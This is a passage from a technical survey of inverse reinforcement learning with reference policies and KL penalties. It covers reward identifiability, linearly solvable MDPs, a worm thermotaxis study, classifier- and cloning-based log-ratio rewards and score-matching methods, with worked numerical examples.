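Other methods restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can recover the reward under strong conditions, such as deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state. When the reward is linear in a list of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the weights are unique unless some combination of the features is potential shaping. The redundant features on the driver's three routes have such a combination. Whether one exists doesn't depend on the true weights, so a researcher can check for it before collecting any demonstrations.

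None of these assumptions can be tested on the behaviour itself, because all the compatible rewards predict the same actions. Belomestny and colleagues therefore describe their least-squares solution as a canonical representative of the compatible rewards, not as the expert's true reward.

### Agreement with maximum likelihood

There are two natural ways to fit a per-decision model. Maximum likelihood looks for the reward whose optimal policy gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. The min-max approach looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable value. It minimises

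J*(r) − average total reward of the demonstrations

where J*(r) is the best expected reward net of penalties. For a reward that is linear in features, with β = 1 and no slack, this is the negative of the earlier dual with J* in place of log Z. In the gamble J* is 0.62, while log Z is 1.18 because it includes the bonus for luck.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how the two approaches are related, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their entropy is relative to a fixed measure over actions, but the argument is easy to write with a reference policy. Summing the formula for the optimal policy over one trajectory gives

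β Σₜ log(π_r(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ)) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − J*(r) − Σₜ δₜ

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)|sₜ, aₜ]

where π_r is the optimal policy for reward r. Each δ measures how much better the next state turned out than expected, and the first one does this for the initial state. So the two objectives differ only by the expert's luck, apart from the factor β and a term in μ that the reward doesn't affect. Luck averages to zero over infinitely many demonstrations, and the two approaches then choose the same reward. It is also zero on every trajectory when the starting state and the dynamics are deterministic, and they then agree on any data set.

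They can differ widely when the dynamics are random and data is limited. Suppose an expert chooses between the safe action and the gamble ten times and gambles three times. The only feature is the number of points the expert ends up with.

| Gambles won | Probability | Average points | Min-max weight | Maximum likelihood weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 12.5% | 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.85 |
| 1 of 3 | 37.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |
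| 2 of 3 | 37.5% | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 3 | 12.5% | 1.3 | infinite | 0.85 |

The expert makes the same choices in every row, and maximum likelihood uses only those choices. The min-max approach has to match the average points, so it treats a lucky expert as one who cares a lot about points and an unlucky expert as one who dislikes them. In the last row no weight is large enough, because no policy averages more than 1. Scoring each gamble at its average payoff would solve the problem here, but in longer tasks luck also determines which states the expert reaches.

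The min-max objective is convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum, but the maximum likelihood loss can be non-convex when the dynamics are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, two actions and one observed trajectory. Two settings of the reward give losses of 1.29 and 1.48, and the setting halfway between them gives 1.64. An algorithm that only takes steps that lower the loss might not get from the worse of the two settings to the better one.

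The disagreement disappears for myopic rewards, even with random dynamics. Their soft value is zero in every state, so no transition is luckier than another. Fitting a log-ratio reward by the min-max approach is then the same as behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions.

### How fast the error falls

For rewards that are linear in the features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the min-max weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove that the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the fitted model's, relative to the best model of this form, falls at the same rate. Earlier guarantees fell as 1/√n, including the bound from Dudík and colleagues when the slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Under the new result, quadrupling the data cuts the excess divergence to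 about a quarter and the typical error in a weight to about half.

In the two-step example, standard large-sample theory gives an error in the estimated weight of about 0.46 with ten demonstrations and 0.23 with forty. This error is the same whether the weight is 1.79, against the first reference policy, or 0.41, against the uniform one, because changing the reference policy shifts the estimate by a known amount.

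The guarantee requires enough demonstrations and features that cannot be combined into a shaping reward, but the expert need not follow the model and the demonstrations need not visit every state. The error measure counts weights less if they barely affect behaviour, so the estimate of such a weight may still be far off. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that no method can improve on the 1/n rate when the expert follows the model and the dynamics are deterministic. The paper reports no experiments.

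Random dynamics leave the rate unchanged but increase the constant in front of it. The constant depends on an effective number of features, which is d in the deterministic case at β = 1 and grows with the variance that random transitions add to the feature counts. For the expert who gambles 27 per cent of the time, random transitions add a variance of 1.08, while the expert's own choices contribute 0.20. The effective number of features is therefore about 6.5 instead of one, so the min-max approach needs about 6.5 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be as accurate as maximum likelihood and as easy to compute as the min-max approach.

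Behavioural cloning achieves the same rate if a policy with d parameters can describe the expert. The statistical case for inferring a reward is therefore strongest when the reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, a driver with only two preferences may need to turn differently at each of a thousand junctions.

### Results that carry over to a reference policy

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorems the reference measure is the same in every state, while a reference policy usually isn't. The gap is small, because the reference policy can again become part of the reward:

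r − β log(π/μ) = (r + β log μ) − β log π

The right-hand side is the payoff of an entropy-seeking agent, which the theorems cover. The added term is fixed, so it cancels in a comparison of two candidate rewards, and potential shaping remains the only ambiguity for a given reference policy. The term also shifts the min-max objective by a constant, which preserves its convexity and its link with maximum likelihood. The reward is no longer purely linear in the weights, but the 1/n rate still holds because the proof depends on how the optimal value changes with the weights, which a fixed term doesn't affect.

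If μ gives some actions zero probability, log μ is infinite and the substitution fails. The proofs still work if μ(·|s) replaces the fixed measure in each state, but the conclusions then apply only to actions in the support of μ(·|s). The theorems also assume the reference policy is known. If a researcher estimates it from data, any error in log μ, multiplied by β, becomes an error in the reward, and more expert demonstrations will not remove that error.

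## Uncontrolled movement as the baseline

When nothing steers them, a pendulum falls, a boat drifts and a crawling worm roughly keeps its course. Control engineers call this movement the passive dynamics. If the passive dynamics serve as the baseline, the KL penalty measures how much the agent steers, and the inferred reward should show what the steering is for.

### Choosing the next state directly

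Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, removed separate actions from the problem. In each state s, the agent picks a probability π(s′|s) for every possible next state and earns

r(s) − KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s))

where p(s′|s) is the passive dynamics and the reward r depends only on the current state. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, argues that an action such as "go left" gets its meaning from the transition probabilities it produces, so the agent may as well choose those.

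Under the controlled transition probabilities π, a move from state s to state s′ incurs a penalty of log(π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)), where p is the passive dynamics. The penalty is negative when π makes the move less likely than p does. Its average over next states drawn from π is the KL divergence. The divergence is infinite if π allows a transition that the passive dynamics never produce, so the agent can't jump straight to its goal unless the passive dynamics could also reach it in one step.

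Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin for which heads carries a one-point penalty and tails carries none. The best policy biases the coin until heads comes up 27 per cent of the time. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, the agent also gambled 27 per cent of the time, but it could not change the coin's odds. In Todorov's example it can, so tilting whole trajectories gives exactly the right behaviour from a given starting state.

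### A linear Bellman equation

Under the best choice of π, the value of a state is its reward plus log Σ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′)). Todorov calls z(s) = exp(V(s)) the desirability of a state. In terms of z,

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

π*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / Σ p(y|s) z(y)

where the last sum runs over all possible next states y. The first equation is linear in z, so ordinary linear algebra can solve it. The general Bellman equations are not linear in this way, because they average V over random next states before exponentiating. Discounting also breaks the linearity, since it raises z(s′) to the power γ.

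Suppose a canal has two stretches, A and B, and a dock beyond B. Each minute away from the dock costs a boat one point. An unsteered boat at A is equally likely to stay there or drift to B, and one at B is equally likely to drift back to A or on to the dock. The dock has a value of zero and hence a desirability of one, so

z(A) = e⁻¹(½z(A) + ½z(B))

z(B) = e⁻¹(½z(A) + ½)

The solution is z(A) ≈ 0.043 and z(B) ≈ 0.192, which correspond to values of −3.14 and −1.65. The steered boat moves from A to B 82 per cent of the time and from B to the dock 96 per cent of the time.

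Solving these equations takes about as much computation as evaluating a single fixed policy. On a task of parking a car on a hill, Todorov's method found an equally good policy about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration.

### Recovering values from observed transitions

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, work backwards from behaviour. At B, the steered boat continues to the dock about 23 times as often as it returns to A, whereas drift alone would make the two equally common. The dock's value must therefore exceed A's by log 23, or about 3.14. Departures from A show in the same way that B's value exceeds A's by 1.49. The reward then follows from

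r(s) = V(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′))

which gives −1 at both A and B, as it should.

With a sample of transitions, their algorithm, OptV, chooses the values V that maximise

Σ a(s′)V(s′) − Σ b(s) log Σ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′))

where a(s′) counts arrivals in state s′ and b(s) counts departures from state s. This is the log-likelihood of the transitions, apart from a term that doesn't involve V. It depends only on the two sets of counts, not on which arrival followed which departure, so the data need not form complete trajectories. The function is concave in V, but not in z.

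Unlike earlier algorithms, OptV never solves the control problem. A variant that searches over rewards directly must solve it at every step. Dvijotham and Todorov show that this variant becomes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the passive dynamics are uniform. On a gridworld with such dynamics, OptV gave the same answer as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning but was about 20 times faster.

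This approach is fast, but it requires a known model of the passive dynamics. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* therefore classes it as model-based and the relative entropy method as model-free.

Dvijotham and Todorov say that the policy determines the reward uniquely, unlike in the general problem. The reward depends only on the state and the agent fully controls the transitions, which excludes most potential shaping. But some ambiguity can remain. If every boat at A had to move to B, it would never choose between B and another destination, so an observer could shift cost from A to B without changing any prediction.

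The reported tests mostly used ideal data. In the gridworld, each algorithm received the exact visit frequencies under the optimal policy, equivalent to an infinite sample. The expert solved an ordinary control problem, outside the class OptV assumes, yet the recovered policy's cost was only 6 per cent above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3 per cent above it on the largest. With 12,000 transitions from a swinging pendulum, a version that learned a separate value for every state did poorly, but one with ten smooth, adjustable functions recovered the value function quite accurately.

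### When the agent cannot reshape transitions

In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) state the main restriction, which is that anything control can accomplish could also happen by chance, and vice versa. Many systems violate this restriction. For example, a boat's engine pushes it forwards, but gusts of wind also push it sideways. A model in which the boat chooses its next position would let it choose the gusts too, so an observer using that model would mistake a lucky gust for good steering.

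The restriction also ties the control cost to the amount of noise. If the passive dynamics move a boat by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, shifting the average movement by u has a control cost of u²/(2σ²). Halving σ therefore quadruples the control cost of the same shift. This is odd for a real boat, because a storm adds noise but hardly makes steering easier. Todorov notes that larger state costs can partly compensate.

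*On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control* (Garrabé, Jesawada and colleagues, 2023) avoids the assumption by restoring separate control inputs. The agent chooses a distribution over inputs, the environment determines the next state, and the KL penalty compares both the input distribution and the environment's response with those of a reference system. Estimating the cost is still a convex problem that doesn't require repeated planning.

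One test of the method used a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright. The reference system was a lighter, shorter pendulum with its own controller, so the baseline movement was controlled. The true cost weighted squared angle 100 times as heavily as squared angular velocity. From 300 data points, the method estimated weights of 3.3 on angle and 2.03 on velocity. The estimated cost used absolute deviations instead of squares, so the weights aren't directly comparable. Still, control based on the estimated cost kept the pendulum upright despite the very different proportions, which suggests that successful control is weak evidence of an accurate cost.

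### Worms in a temperature gradient

The worm *C. elegans* seeks the temperature at which it grew up with food and avoids one at which it starved. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, adapted OptV to find out how it does this. They kept worms at 20 °C, with or without food, then placed 80 to 150 at a time on a plate with a steady temperature gradient. Each plate covered 14–20, 17–23 or 20–26 °C, so worms seeking 20 °C had to climb the gradient, stay near the middle or descend it, respectively. Software tracked the worms for 60 minutes.

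A worm doesn't know its position on the plate, so the state consisted of the temperature T and its rate of change, dT. Earlier work had shown that a pair of sensory neurons called AFD responds to this rate. For the passive dynamics, Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that an unsteered worm keeps crawling in roughly the same direction:

T′ = T + dT·Δt + noise

dT′ = dT + noise

where Δt is the time between observations and both noise terms are normally distributed.

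They divided the possible states into a grid and estimated a value for each cell, penalising differences between neighbouring cells. In a test on simulated data, this smoothing reduced the squared error by 88 per cent. They chose the strength of the penalty and the width of the noise by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to eight-ninths of the data and testing its predictions on the rest.

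For fed worms, the value function peaks at 20 °C when the temperature is not changing. It has two ridges. One is diagonal, because warming is more valuable below 20 °C and cooling is more valuable above it. The other follows a zero rate of change across temperatures, which matches the worms' known tendency to crawl along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, the value is lower at 20 °C than at nearby temperatures, and the diagonal ridge is missing.

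Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied worms without particular sensory neurons.

| Worms | Where they went | Diagonal ridge | Constant-temperature ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Towards 20 °C | Yes | Yes |
| Starved | Dispersed, avoiding high temperatures | No | Yes |
| Fed, without AFD neurons | Towards the cold | No | No |
| Fed, without AWC neurons | Towards 20 °C | Yes | Yes |
| Fed, without ASI neurons | Towards 20 °C | Yes | Yes |

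The AFD result fits what these neurons are known to sense. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that starved worms escape 20 °C using only the absolute temperature, but the remaining ridge means that the rate of temperature change still affects how they move.

Several checks support the findings for fed worms. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25 °C and followed the fitted model gathered around 20 °C. Worms without ASI neurons still navigate normally, and they served as a replication in a second strain. Yamaguchi and colleagues also shuffled the temperature records into 1,000 artificial data sets that kept the original autocorrelation, the degree to which each temperature resembles those just before it. Both ridges were stronger in the real data than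 in the shuffled data (p < 0.001 for each).

The method did not capture sharp turns, which are rare compared with the long runs between them. None of the checks used a measure of reward independent of behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of around 0.3 between inferred reward and measured dopamine in mice that explored an arena freely. The correlation is modest, but it does not depend on the behavioural model being right.

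### If the passive dynamics are wrong

The value function has to account for any difference between the observed movement and the assumed passive dynamics. Suppose nobody is steering the boat, but a current carries it from A to B, and from B to the dock, 80 per cent of the time. An observer who still assumes even drift would infer a reward of about −0.92 at A and 0.47 at B, mistaking the current for a dislike of A and a liking for B.

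In the worm study, the ridge at constant temperature seems most vulnerable to this error. Suppose an unsteered worm gradually curves, so that its rate of warming or cooling shrinks by an average of 10 per cent per time step. If the noise is normally distributed, this worm behaves exactly like one that values a constant temperature, whose rate persists on average when unsteered and whose noise has 11 per cent more variance. Cross-validation can't distinguish the two worms, because it chooses the noise width to fit and both descriptions then make the same predictions. The simulation check can't distinguish them either.

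The shuffled data are more informative because they keep the autocorrelation of the real records. A ridge that came only from this kind of shrinkage should therefore appear in them at about the same strength. The real ridge was stronger, which is evidence that the worms do more than curve passively. But the test doesn't show how much of the ridge's height comes from the mistaken baseline.

Comparisons between groups are safer if the groups move alike when temperature isn't guiding them, since they then share the same error. The loss of the diagonal ridge in starved worms is therefore more convincing than the exact height of either ridge. But hunger may also change how worms crawl, which would make the error differ between the groups. Tracking fed and starved worms on a plate of uniform temperature would help, because researchers could then lay those paths over a gradient and calculate the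 temperatures each group would have met by unguided movement.

### Default policies in human planning

A person's baseline may be a habit instead of a physical tendency. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) proposes that the brain plans around a default policy and penalizes departures from it. In their model, the brain stores a map of how close states are to one another under the default policy. When the goal changes, it can reuse the map to find a new plan with a linear calculation like Todorov's. In simulated decision trees with seven levels of choices and random costs, this method found paths with close to the lowest total cost.

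The convenience comes with a bias towards the default. Piray and Daw use this to explain why people struggle with the Stroop task, in which they must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Reading the word is the default response, and overriding it carries a penalty in the same units as reward.

Their evidence is a set of simulations that reproduce known effects, and these use a uniform default unless otherwise stated. The case for habits as a non-uniform baseline is therefore plausible but indirect. Such a baseline would matter to an observer who infers preferences from behaviour. Suppose someone reads the word 90 per cent of the time by default. To name the ink colour 95 per cent of the time, they need an incentive of about 5.1 points, compared with 2.9 for someone without the habit. With no incentive, they would read the word 90 per cent of the time, and an observer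 who assumed a uniform baseline would infer a 2.2-point preference for reading.

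## Computing the reward from the ratio of expert to reference policy

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods solve a control problem for every candidate reward, which is usually the step that takes the most computation. The inversion formula removes the need for this step when the log-ratio, β log(π_E/μ), can be estimated from data. Researchers have estimated it by training a classifier, cloning the expert, or comparing how the two policies' log probabilities change with the action.

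### Telling expert and baseline transitions apart

Suppose we mix records of 1,000 of the driver's evenings with 1,000 evenings from the rest of the town. The driver took the motorway on 700 evenings and the others on 600, so the odds that a motorway evening belongs to the driver are 700 to 600. The logarithm of these odds, about 0.15, is the log-ratio reward for the motorway at β = 1. If the two samples differ in size, we correct for this by adding the logarithm of the number of baseline samples divided by the number of expert samples to the log-odds. When there are too many states to count, a trained classifier can estimate the odds. Training it requires examples of the baseline's behaviour but not its action probabilities, which nobody knew for the table tennis players.

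Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, applied this idea to Todorov's framework, in which the agent chooses its next state directly. With a discount factor γ, the log-ratio for a move from s to s′ is

β log(π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

For the steered boat on the canal, the move from A to B has a log-ratio of log(0.82/0.5), or about 0.49, which equals −1 − 1.65 + 3.14. Uchibe builds the right-hand side into the classifier. One neural network outputs r, another outputs V, and together they give the log odds that a transition came from the expert. Training the classifier therefore fits the reward and the value function together. A separate classifier, which takes only single states as input, corrects for differences in which states the expert and the baseline visit. The data need not include actions.

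Uchibe tested the method on six Atari games, using 1.5 million frames of play by three people as the expert data. A random player lost too quickly to provide useful baseline data, so Uchibe took one random action from each state in the human games and recorded the next state. The expert and baseline states are then the same, so the classifier for single states is unnecessary. But this requires a simulator that can restart from any state, so it can't be done on a real robot.

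The estimated value function V was more useful than the estimated reward. In all six games, ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own score was fastest when it started from V. Starting from V has the same effect as potential shaping. Policies trained on the estimated reward reached lower final scores, although those that also started from V slightly outscored the human players at Enduro and Seaquest.

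For the board game Reversi, the expert data came from the winners of games between three simple programs, one of which moved at random. The baseline data came from games between two random players. Estimating the reward from these data took about 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for a deep maximum entropy method that solves the control problem repeatedly. Policies trained on the two rewards performed about equally well. A method that samples trajectories near the demonstrations took 1.7 hours, but its reward was slightly less effective.

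Uchibe describes the strong dependence on the baseline data as a major limitation. Some dependence is unavoidable because the reference policy defines the reward, but large log-ratios are also hard to estimate. A log-ratio of 10 means that the baseline makes a move once for every 22,000 times the expert does, so the 100,000 baseline transitions in the Reversi test would include at most a handful of examples of such a move. If the expert and baseline data don't overlap at all, the classifier can separate them perfectly, and the size of the reward then depends on the network's regularisation and on when training stops. The method also inherits the assumption that the agent can reshape its transitions freely.

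### When the learner is the baseline

The two data sets overlap more if the baseline is a learner that gradually comes to resemble the expert. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses such a learner. The method repeatedly collects trajectories from the current policy, trains a classifier to separate them from the expert's, and uses the classifier's log odds as a reward to improve the policy. It therefore has to alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, which Uchibe's method avoids.

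It also makes the log odds a moving target. For the driver who takes the three routes 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, they are:

| Learner's current behaviour | Motorway | Main road | Back streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (one third each) | 0.74 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Like the town (60, 30 and 10 per cent) | 0.15 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Like the driver | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the learner succeeds, the log odds contain no information about the driver's preferences. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) therefore notes that the final classifier of an adversarial method cannot serve as a reward for training a new policy from scratch.

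Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning gets around this in the same way as the GAN version of guided cost learning, by giving the classifier the learner's own probabilities. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) writes the classifier as

D(s, a) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

f = r(s, a) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where π is the learner's policy and φ is a learned shaping function. The log odds are f − log π(a|s), and at the optimum f equals log π_E(a|s). For the driver, this gives −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, which are the numbers in the table's first row minus log 3. The reward that remains is therefore the log-ratio against a uniform reference policy, up to a constant and shaping, even though the classifier's baseline was the learner throughout.

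Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, show how the two classifiers are related. Their agent's reward includes an entropy bonus and a KL penalty for departing from a baseline policy, which is the learner's current policy. Their classifier reduces to Uchibe's if the entropy bonus is removed, and to the adversarial one if the KL penalty and the correction for differences in visited states are removed. In their simulated movement tasks, the entropy bonus had ten times the weight of the KL penalty, so their method was close to the adversarial version. Their method outperformed five alternatives on all six tasks. In a test with a robot arm, the classifier for single states was vital when the learner and the expert started from different positions.

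A classifier trained alongside the learner can also fall behind it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models adversarially, warns that updating the classifier only once per policy update leaves the reward noisy and easy to exploit. To counter this, it reuses samples from earlier rounds, updates the classifier several times per round and caps the rewards.

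### Cloning the expert

With behavioural cloning, estimating the log-ratio takes no baseline data at all. Watson and colleagues call their method coherent soft imitation learning. It has three steps:

1. Fit a policy to the expert's states and actions by supervised learning.
2. Subtract the reference policy's log probability from the clone's and multiply by the temperature. The result is the reward.
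3. Improve the clone by reinforcement learning on this reward, at a lower temperature.

The method takes a reference policy whose probabilities are easy to compute and demonstrations that include actions, and it returns a reward and an improved policy. At the original temperature, the cloned policy is already optimal for this reward, so the reward does not push the policy away from what it has learned. When Watson and colleagues started two rival methods from a cloned policy, those methods' randomly initialised rewards quickly undid the cloning.

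Lowering the temperature lets the third step improve the policy. At the original temperature, the soft value of every state is zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. Suppose the clone takes the driver's three routes from a junction with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reference policy is uniform, and the temperature falls from 1 to ½. The probability of taking the motorway rises from 0.7 to 0.91, and the junction's soft value rises from zero to 0.24. A junction where the clone matches the reference policy adds nothing to the value. An agent that has strayed from the demonstrated routes therefore has a reason to return to them, which cloning alone does not provide.

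Watson and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a uniform reference policy produced divergent policies. Their third step therefore uses the clone as the reference policy and penalises departures from it, while the reward still measures the clone's departure from the uniform policy.

### Why the clone must fall back to the reference policy

In states with demonstrations, the log-ratio should be positive for the expert's actions and negative for others. In states without demonstrations, the log-ratio should be zero for every action, because there is no evidence about which action is better. The clone and the reference policy must therefore assign the same action probabilities in those states.

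Ordinary neural networks instead typically favour actions at the limits of the permitted range when they are far from their training data. Suppose the driver's clone gives a left turn a probability of 0.98 at an unfamiliar junction with three exits. The reward for turning left is then log(0.98 × 3), or about 1.08. This is higher than the 0.74 for taking the motorway, so reinforcement learning would send the driver to the unfamiliar junction to turn left.

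If the states are few and discrete, one can start from the reference policy's probabilities and change them only where there are data. For continuous states, Watson and colleagues use a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions and treat that layer's weights as uncertain. This approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to a fixed prior as the distance from the data grows.

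The approximation isn't perfect, so the method also refines the reward during training, raising it on the demonstrations and lowering it on the agent's own behaviour. This brings back some adversarial training, though from a much better starting point. The refinement helped most when demonstrations were scarce.

Tasks that end on success need another correction. The rewards along the demonstrated path are mostly positive, so a robot can collect more reward by hovering near the goal than by finishing. Watson and colleagues subtract an upper bound from the reward, which makes it negative at every step. Unlike potential shaping, subtracting a constant at every step favours shorter episodes. If the reference policy is uniform, the subtraction also cancels log μ. The reference policy then affects the reward only through the clone's behaviour away from the data.

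In a small simulated problem with one goal and one forbidden state, the clone did as well as the expert. When Watson and colleagues added a wind that disturbed every movement, the clone's score fell to 0.002, compared with 0.052 for the expert and 0.044 for their method. A method with a classifier-based reward also scored 0.044, so the advantage over cloning came from planning with a learned reward, not from this way of estimating it. Their method had a clearer advantage over adversarial training on tasks with a simulated robot hand, where the adversarial methods were unstable.

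The method solved some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone was ineffective. But when a clone failed despite plenty of demonstrations, as in fitting a nut onto a peg using camera images, the full method failed too. Watson and colleagues could not predict when a clone would be good enough to supply the reward.

### Large robot behaviour models

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) extended the method to robot policies with billions of parameters that learn from very large collections of demonstrations. They used Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5 model. Training the whole model with reinforcement learning would take too much computation, so they froze it and trained a small policy beside it. The robot carries out the average of the two models' actions.

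In a more common design, the small policy learns a correction to add to the large model's action. With the log-ratio reward, this design succeeded less often on two of six simulated tasks and about equally often on the rest. Scherer and colleagues suggest that a policy cloned from the corrections describes the large model's errors instead of the expert's behaviour, so its log-ratio separates expert actions from other actions less clearly.

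They also changed the networks. In the original version, parameters grew explosively during training, so they added normalisation to limit this. They gave each camera its own, larger image encoder and computed the KL penalty with an exact formula instead of estimating it from samples.

The simulated tasks used 200 demonstrations each. The table compares the large model alone, the new method, and ResFit, which learns corrections from a reward for success. The last column shows the large model trained on 2,000 demonstrations per task.

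| Task | Large model | With log-ratio reward | ResFit | Large model, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 96% | 96% | – |
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Mug cleanup | 68% | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% | 2% |
| Nut assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% | 54% |
| Hammer cleanup | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

These are median success rates over five training runs. The paper's abstract reports at least 90 per cent success on five tasks, but the medians reach that level on only four. ResFit's result on threading also varied widely, with an upper quartile of 96 per cent. The log-ratio reward's most consistent advantage was in early training, when performance never dropped below the large model's, whereas ResFit's performance fell at first on four of the six tasks.

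Scherer and colleagues also tested a version with the same kind of networks, cloned starting policy and demonstrations, but with a sparse task reward in place of the log-ratio. It succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time on five of the six tasks. This suggests that the log-ratio reward matters a great deal, but this version also lacked the penalty for departing from the clone, which could explain part of the difference. The log-ratio version also learns from feedback about the task. Its reward is negative at every step and a success signal ends the episode, so the signal acts as a reward for finishing.

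On a real robot arm pushing a cube along a track, the method was nearly perfect after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. The large model succeeded only about half the time after training on 50,000 additional samples from human experts. Practice therefore helped more than the same amount of extra demonstration, at least on a task where the cube slips easily and the robot must correct its own errors. Scherer and colleagues warn that the reward will also reinforce an expert's bad habits, such as hesitation.

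### Matching gradients

Cloning requires a policy whose log probability is easy to compute, and such policies are often too simple for an expert who does the same task in several ways. Diffusion policies are more flexible. They generate an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The trained network supplies the *score*, which is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the action. A small change to the action in the direction of the score makes it more typical of the expert.

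*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* recovers a reward from this gradient. The formula for the optimal policy implies that

∇ₐ log π_E(a|s) − ∇ₐ log μ(a|s) = ∇ₐQ(s, a)/β

The soft value V has dropped out because it doesn't depend on the action.

Suppose a driver's speed is normally distributed with a mean of 50 miles an hour and a standard deviation of 5, while the town's drivers average 45 with a standard deviation of 10. At 50 the driver's score is zero, because that is the driver's most common speed. The town's score is −0.05, because slower speeds are more typical of the town. The difference is 0.05, so at β = 1 the value Q is rising at 50, and it peaks at about 51.7. According to this model, the driver would like to go slightly faster than 50 but drives slower because of the town's habits. With a uniform reference policy, Q would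 peak at 50.

The full method runs through these steps once, on fixed data:

1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations.
2. Fit a network for Q whose gradient matches the difference between the two scores near the expert's actions. Also require Q to be higher for each expert action than for slightly altered versions of it, by a set margin.
3. Estimate V from actions sampled from the reference policy. V(s) is the number that makes the average of exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) equal to one.
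4. Add an offset to Q and V in each state, because the gradient shows only how actions compare within a state. Choose offsets that keep the implied rewards small and make the value zero where the task ends, then estimate V again.
5. Train a reward network to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

The offsets in step 4 select one reward from those that differ by potential shaping, as does the least-squares criterion of Belomestny and colleagues. Results were consistently worse without the offsets.

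Chen and colleagues compared the method with eight others on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a block-pushing task and a robot hand that turns a pen. The running times below include training the diffusion policy. The correlations are between the recovered and true rewards on the same states and actions.

| Task | Fastest alternative (hours) | Loop-free method (hours) | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
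|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Large maze | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 | 1.87 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Block pushing | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Pen | 3.79 | 1.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The loop-free method took 41 to 69 per cent less time than the fastest alternative. However, it produces only a reward, while many of the alternatives also produce a policy. Anyone who wants a policy from the loop-free method must still run reinforcement learning on that reward. The method's average correlations were 0.77 and 0.85, while the best averages among the other methods were 0.69 and 0.76.

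A high correlation does not guarantee a useful reward. Policies trained on the recovered reward reached the goal 98 per cent of the time in the small maze but only 31 per cent in the large one, where the linear correlation was slightly higher. A low correlation can also be misleading, because the two rewards may differ only by potential shaping.

The method is sensitive to the settings in step 2. The diffusion policy learns scores for noisy actions, which approximate the expert's own scores only when the noise is small. With eight times the usual noise, success in the small maze fell from 98 to 68 per cent. Halving the margin reduced success to 57 per cent, and doubling it reduced success to 61. The sensitivity to the margin is a concern because the margin has no basis in the expert's behaviour. If the scores were exact, they would already determine how Q varies between nearby actions.

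Performance also fell with fewer demonstrations, since the method learns Q only around the demonstrated actions. The method needs continuous actions, because a discrete choice, such as turning left or right, has no gradient. It also requires a reference policy whose gradient is known. When Chen and colleagues replaced a uniform reference policy with a Gaussian one, the learned policies did better on one task and worse on two.

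## How the choice of reference policy changes the recovered reward

Two researchers who observe the same expert but assume different reference policies can recover rewards that rank the expert's actions differently. This can happen even in a single choice among three actions.

### One choice among three actions

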